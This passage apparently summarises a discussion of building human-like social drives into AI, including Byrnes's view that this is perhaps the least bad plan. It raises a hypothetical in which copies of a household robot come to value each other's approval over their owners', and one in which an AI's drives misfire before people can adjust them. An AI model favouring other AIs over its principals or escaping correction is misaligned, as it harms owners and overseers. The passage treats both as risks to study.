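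Copying this drive into a machine would require a detailed account of how the brain produces it, and Byrnes says nobody has one yet. He is somewhat encouraged that some very capable people have good values, and suggests that designers could make some drives weaker or stronger than they are in humans. But he describes the idea as perhaps the least bad plausible plan.

Humans also find ways around their social drives. Some ignore suffering because it is too painful to think about, and others spend their time with fictional characters instead of people. A powerful AI could change its surroundings much faster than humans have, and the second commenter worried that its drives would misfire before anyone could adjust them. Earlier generations could usually repair their parents' mistakes, but that might no longer be possible.

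It is also uncertain whose approval the machine would want. Byrnes says designers would have to think carefully about whether its social feelings attached to humans, animals, other AIs or even teddy bears. If many copies of a household robot could talk to each other, they might come to care more about one another's admiration than about their owners'.
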